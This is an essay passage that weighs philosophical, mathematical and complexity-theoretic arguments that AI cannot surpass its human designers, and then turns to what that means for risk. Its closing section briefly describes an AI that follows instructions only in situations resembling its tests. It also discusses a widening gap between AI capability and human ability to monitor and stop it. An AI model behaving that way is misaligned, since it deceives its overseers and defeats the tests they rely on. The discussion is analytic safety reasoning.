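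METR's figures do not refute this. If AI raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 to 2 times the old rate, the progress the company makes in 12 months would have taken 20 months without AI. Weaker models would then have contributed a lot to stronger ones, but people could have made the same progress on their own, only later. Showing that the weaker models were indispensable would require an improvement that people could not have made without them, even with more time.

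But if all the important intelligence comes from people, as the defender holds, handing more of the research to models should eventually slow progress. Anthropic estimates that the share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026, and METR found that the company's models were improving faster than before. This is only weak evidence against the defender's position, because people may have kept the hardest work and delegated the easiest. A stronger test would be for a company to let one model choose the research problems, run the experiments and train its successor, while people supplied only the chips, the data and a final exam that the model had never seen. The model would still depend on things it had not made, as human researchers do.

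## What the path leaves standing of other arguments against superhuman AI

Someone who gives up the designer-limit claim may have other reasons to think that AI will never surpass humans in general. Whether a step-by-step path from a weaker system answers them depends on the premise:

| Premise | Effect of a step-by-step path |
|---|---|
| People cannot build what they do not understand | Refutes it |
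| Some human thinking is beyond any computer | None |
| A machine with general intelligence would need a predictive model of the brain | Weakens it |
| Learning human-like behaviour from data would take an impossible amount of computation | None |
| Superhuman AI is possible, but too expensive or too close to physical limits | Leaves it open |

Where the path has no effect, we have to look at the evidence for the premise itself.

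### Building without understanding

Erik Larson wrote in a 2021 book that nobody had "the slightest clue" how to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with the full range of human abilities. Landgrebe and Smith (2022) quote him with approval in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Larson thinks that human intelligence depends on abduction, roughly the ability to guess a good explanation for what one has seen, and that nobody knows how to program it.

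This would be a serious problem if someone had to write the program for abduction line by line, but a designer can specify a process without specifying its product. Samuel didn't know which features of a checkers position mattered, and his program learned which ones did. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport 2024) quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who made the same point about flight in the 1970s: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport adds that Landgrebe and Smith themselves count steam engines and computers among the systems too complex to analyse fully, and people built both.

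Designers still need to choose a kind of program that could be intelligent, a way of changing it, and an evaluator that can recognize improvement. The less they understand, the longer the search is likely to take. So part of the objection remains as a reason to doubt whether they can find a good enough evaluator and enough resources for the search, but it doesn't show that building an AI smarter than its designers is impossible.

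### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine can match the human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine, M, can prove exactly the statements of arithmetic that a human mathematician can.
2. Gödel's method gives a sentence, G, that amounts to "M cannot prove this sentence". If M is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true.
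3. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that M can't, and M doesn't match the mathematician after all.

Step 3 is the weak one. The reasoning shows only that *if* M is consistent, then G is true, and M can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that M is consistent. A machine that could do everything a mathematician can might have billions of adjustable weights, and nobody could tell by inspecting them that it would never contradict itself. The mathematician might not be consistent either.

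The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than him.

If Lucas and Penrose were right, building AI in steps wouldn't help. When each program in a series writes the next, the whole series is one long computation, so an ability that no computer can have would still be missing after a million steps. Bringsjord's argument about classes of machine has the same consequence. Lucas's argument allows for improving a machine M by adding its Gödel sentence G to its axioms, but the improved machine then has a Gödel sentence of its own.

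Rapaport (2022) holds in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of thinking is not computable. No such argument is generally accepted, unlike the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable.

Penrose's main example of thinking that computers can't do was mathematical insight, but in 2026 AI systems settled the invariant subspace problem and proved the Unique Games Conjecture. These results don't strictly contradict Lucas, whose conclusion is about everything a mathematician could ever establish. A machine might solve every famous problem and still miss some truth that a person could see. But anyone who believes in non-computable insight must now accept that it wasn't needed for problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which makes it a poor reason to expect machines to remain behind us.

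### Whether a machine needs a model of the brain

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have a different argument:

1. The only way to engineer an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
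5. So AGI is impossible.

In complex systems, as Landgrebe and Smith define them, behaviour depends on more than the last step or two, and averaging loses information. For example, how someone answers a remark may depend on a quarrel ten years ago, and averaging over many people would lose that information. Landgrebe and Smith say their conclusion holds for all future software and even for intelligence at the level of a crow, and they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They also conclude that there can be no intelligence explosion, because a machine that designs more intelligent machines would at first need to persuade people to help it, and only an AGI could do that.

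If their premises are true, iteration can't help, because every successor would still be a computer program. But the step-by-step path is a reason to doubt premise 1. Evolution produced brains without a model of one, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best Go players without anyone modelling how a player's brain works. Landgrebe and Smith reply that success at Go shows only what AI can do where fixed rules determine everything, and that DeepMind's engineers gave the program carefully prepared examples. The first AlphaGo was given such examples, but AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from. The point about fixed rules is a fair warning against generalizing from Go, though it doesn't show that emulating a brain is the only alternative.

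Rapaport objects that "cannot" in premise 3 could mean either that we know of no way to model complex systems or that no way is possible. The argument works only if no way is possible, and establishing that would take a proof like the one for the halting problem. Landgrebe and Smith instead go through the existing methods and find them all inadequate. They add that great physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg thought the necessary breakthrough would never come. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He also points out that the textbook Landgrebe and Smith mainly rely on for complex systems describes such systems as "algorithmic".

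The closest they come to a general proof is the claim that any approximation to a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. Suppose a model of someone's brain starts with an error of one part in a million, and the error doubles every second. After 20 seconds the error is as large as the quantity being modeled, so the model can't predict what that person will say a minute from now. But an AGI only has to say something sensible, not what a particular person would have said. A weather simulation also diverges from the real weather after a couple of weeks, but it still produces realistic storms.

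Rapaport's second objection is similar. People get by with incomplete models of the world, and a self-driving car only has to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers to be an improvement. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is with a ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

Their prediction about language has held up badly. According to Rapaport, they call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and say it is impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network that responds appropriately in any conversation. Their book came out in August 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. Chatbots now talk about almost any subject, although they still make mistakes. In 2024 Rapaport thought that such programs only appeared to understand language, but that is a different objection from saying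 they can't respond appropriately.

Landgrebe and Smith also use turbulence as one of the simplest examples of a complex system that nobody can model. OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem doesn't refute this. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and knowing the answer doesn't let anyone predict a particular turbulent flow.

A more relevant test is whether AI can partly predict human societies, which Landgrebe and Smith also regard as complex systems. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compared predictions from AI models' theories with those from human scientists' theories. The AI theories fitted the data better on two of the four tasks. On an especially hard task about gender inequality, AI and the average human scientist both did little better than chance, while specialists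 and senior scientists did much better. Both people and AI could sometimes make useful predictions about society without an exact model of it.

### The claim that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Some problems have solutions that nobody could find in a reasonable time. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that building a human-like AI by learning from data is such a problem. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation, and so that a human-like program could exist, but they deny that any engineer could find it.

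They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that meets the condition

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours people might show in s. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and five are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 0.5% of the time, and A might only need to succeed 0.6% of the time.

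Dr. Ingenia's situation is far better than any real engineer's. Her data contain no errors, she can use any present or future method, and she knows that a suitable program exists. She doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable for her, it must be intractable for real engineers. Their proof has four steps:

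1. Take a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We get strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and we have to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard.
2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has an efficient learning method. Give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
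3. Test the program it produces on new strings. If the program does better than guessing, answer "perfect", and otherwise answer "chance".
4. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible. So Dr. Ingenia has no efficient learning method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like but is wrong in a vast number of situations. If they are right, building AI in steps would not avoid the problem, because their theorem covers every method, including one that takes a manageable number of manageable steps.

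Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method has to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the proof gives it strings and labels that may be unrelated to it. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those strings. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, which computer scientists already knew.

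The number of examples needed to learn a rule depends heavily on the rule's structure. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits. If an encryption program with a secret key labels each string, a billion examples may not help predict the label of the next one. But if the label always equals one particular bit of the string, about 20 examples are normally enough to identify that bit. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players almost always make legal moves.

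Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out things computers can already do. Every step of the proof still works if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that computers learned to classify in the 2010s. The reasoning would even imply that no computer can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

To repair the proof, someone would need to define human behaviour mathematically and show that learning it is as hard as learning arbitrary patterns. They might argue that people with pen and paper can carry out any procedure, including encryption. An AI couldn't learn to predict the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret random key, but other people can't either, so human-level intelligence hardly requires it. The repair would also have to account for real learning methods favouring some patterns over others. Image-recognition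 networks, for instance, have a design that suits photographs.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* also presents their proof as a case where formal definitions help expose a flaw.

Even a sound proof would not rule out superhuman AI, because it would be about behaving like a human, and a superhuman machine should often behave differently, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go.

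Van Rooij and colleagues' advice to their own field doesn't depend on the theorem. They reject "makeism", the view that building a mind is enough to explain it. Search and training give a good reason to reject it, because they can produce a capable machine that its makers can't explain.

### Cost, data and physical limits

Many sceptics accept that superhuman AI is possible but think it will cost too much, run out of data or reach some physical limit. A step-by-step path doesn't refute them, because it works only if someone can carry out every step. But their objections, like most of Thorstad's and Chollet's, are about how far and how fast AI will improve, and answering those questions requires measurements.

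AI's past growth is a poor guide to its limits. Landgrebe and Smith quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun's warning that the first part of an S-shaped curve looks a lot like an exponential. Suppose that human level is 1 on some scale, and that AI improves by 10% a year at first but more slowly as it approaches a ceiling. At 0.01, it will be improving by 9.9% a year if the ceiling is 0.9 and by 10.0% if the ceiling is 200. With noisy data, nobody could tell a limit just below human level from one far above it. Where AI has already passed the best humans, as in Go, we know that the ceiling is above human level.

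Physical limits would prevent superhuman AI only if they capped intelligence at or below human level, and nothing suggests that they do. A brain runs on about 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses five million times as much, so energy would be an obstacle only if computers were millions of times less efficient than brains at the same work. They may be for some kinds of work, but engineers can improve their efficiency.

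Data and money will probably limit some abilities more than others. Medicine, for instance, depends on slow clinical trials, unlike Go. An AI scientist that cost $10,000 an hour might be worth it for designing a new drug but far too expensive for routine work.

### What this means for risk

Landgrebe and Smith tell readers who fear that AI will take over to "relax", because they think AGI is impossible. If their argument fails, readers lose that reason to relax. The designer's limited intelligence doesn't give them another, because it doesn't by itself prevent the designer from building something smarter. Rapaport also notes that an AGI that failed to understand a pun might still rule the world.

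The answer to the argument from ignorance is that people can build a machine without understanding how it works. This is also a reason for concern, because they may then be unable to predict or direct what it does. Suppose one system always follows its instructions, and another follows them only in situations like those in the tests. Both get the same score, so selection can't distinguish them. A designer could find out which is which by studying how the systems work, but search and training don't automatically provide that understanding.

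Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, monitor and stop them. They write it as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where t is time, but stress that nobody has a common unit for the two quantities. The gap may grow while safeguards remain adequate, or stay the same even though the safeguards were never adequate.

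None of this shows that superhuman AI will come soon. A path can exist and still take centuries if each step requires a long experiment. This also doesn't show that AI will improve quickly once it passes human level, since later improvements may be small or expensive.

Even if people can build superhuman AI, disaster doesn't necessarily follow. Sienicki and Sienicki break one possible route to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss into six transitions, from a hazardous use of AI through real-world harm and failed intervention to a catastrophe from which people can't recover. Each transition needs its own argument. They give no probabilities, but the likelihood of the whole sequence depends heavily on them. If each transition has a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole sequence has a chance of under 2%. If each has a 90% chance, the total is about 53%. Other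 routes would add to the risk, and some don't require superhuman AI, because people can do great harm with more limited systems or give them control over things that matter.
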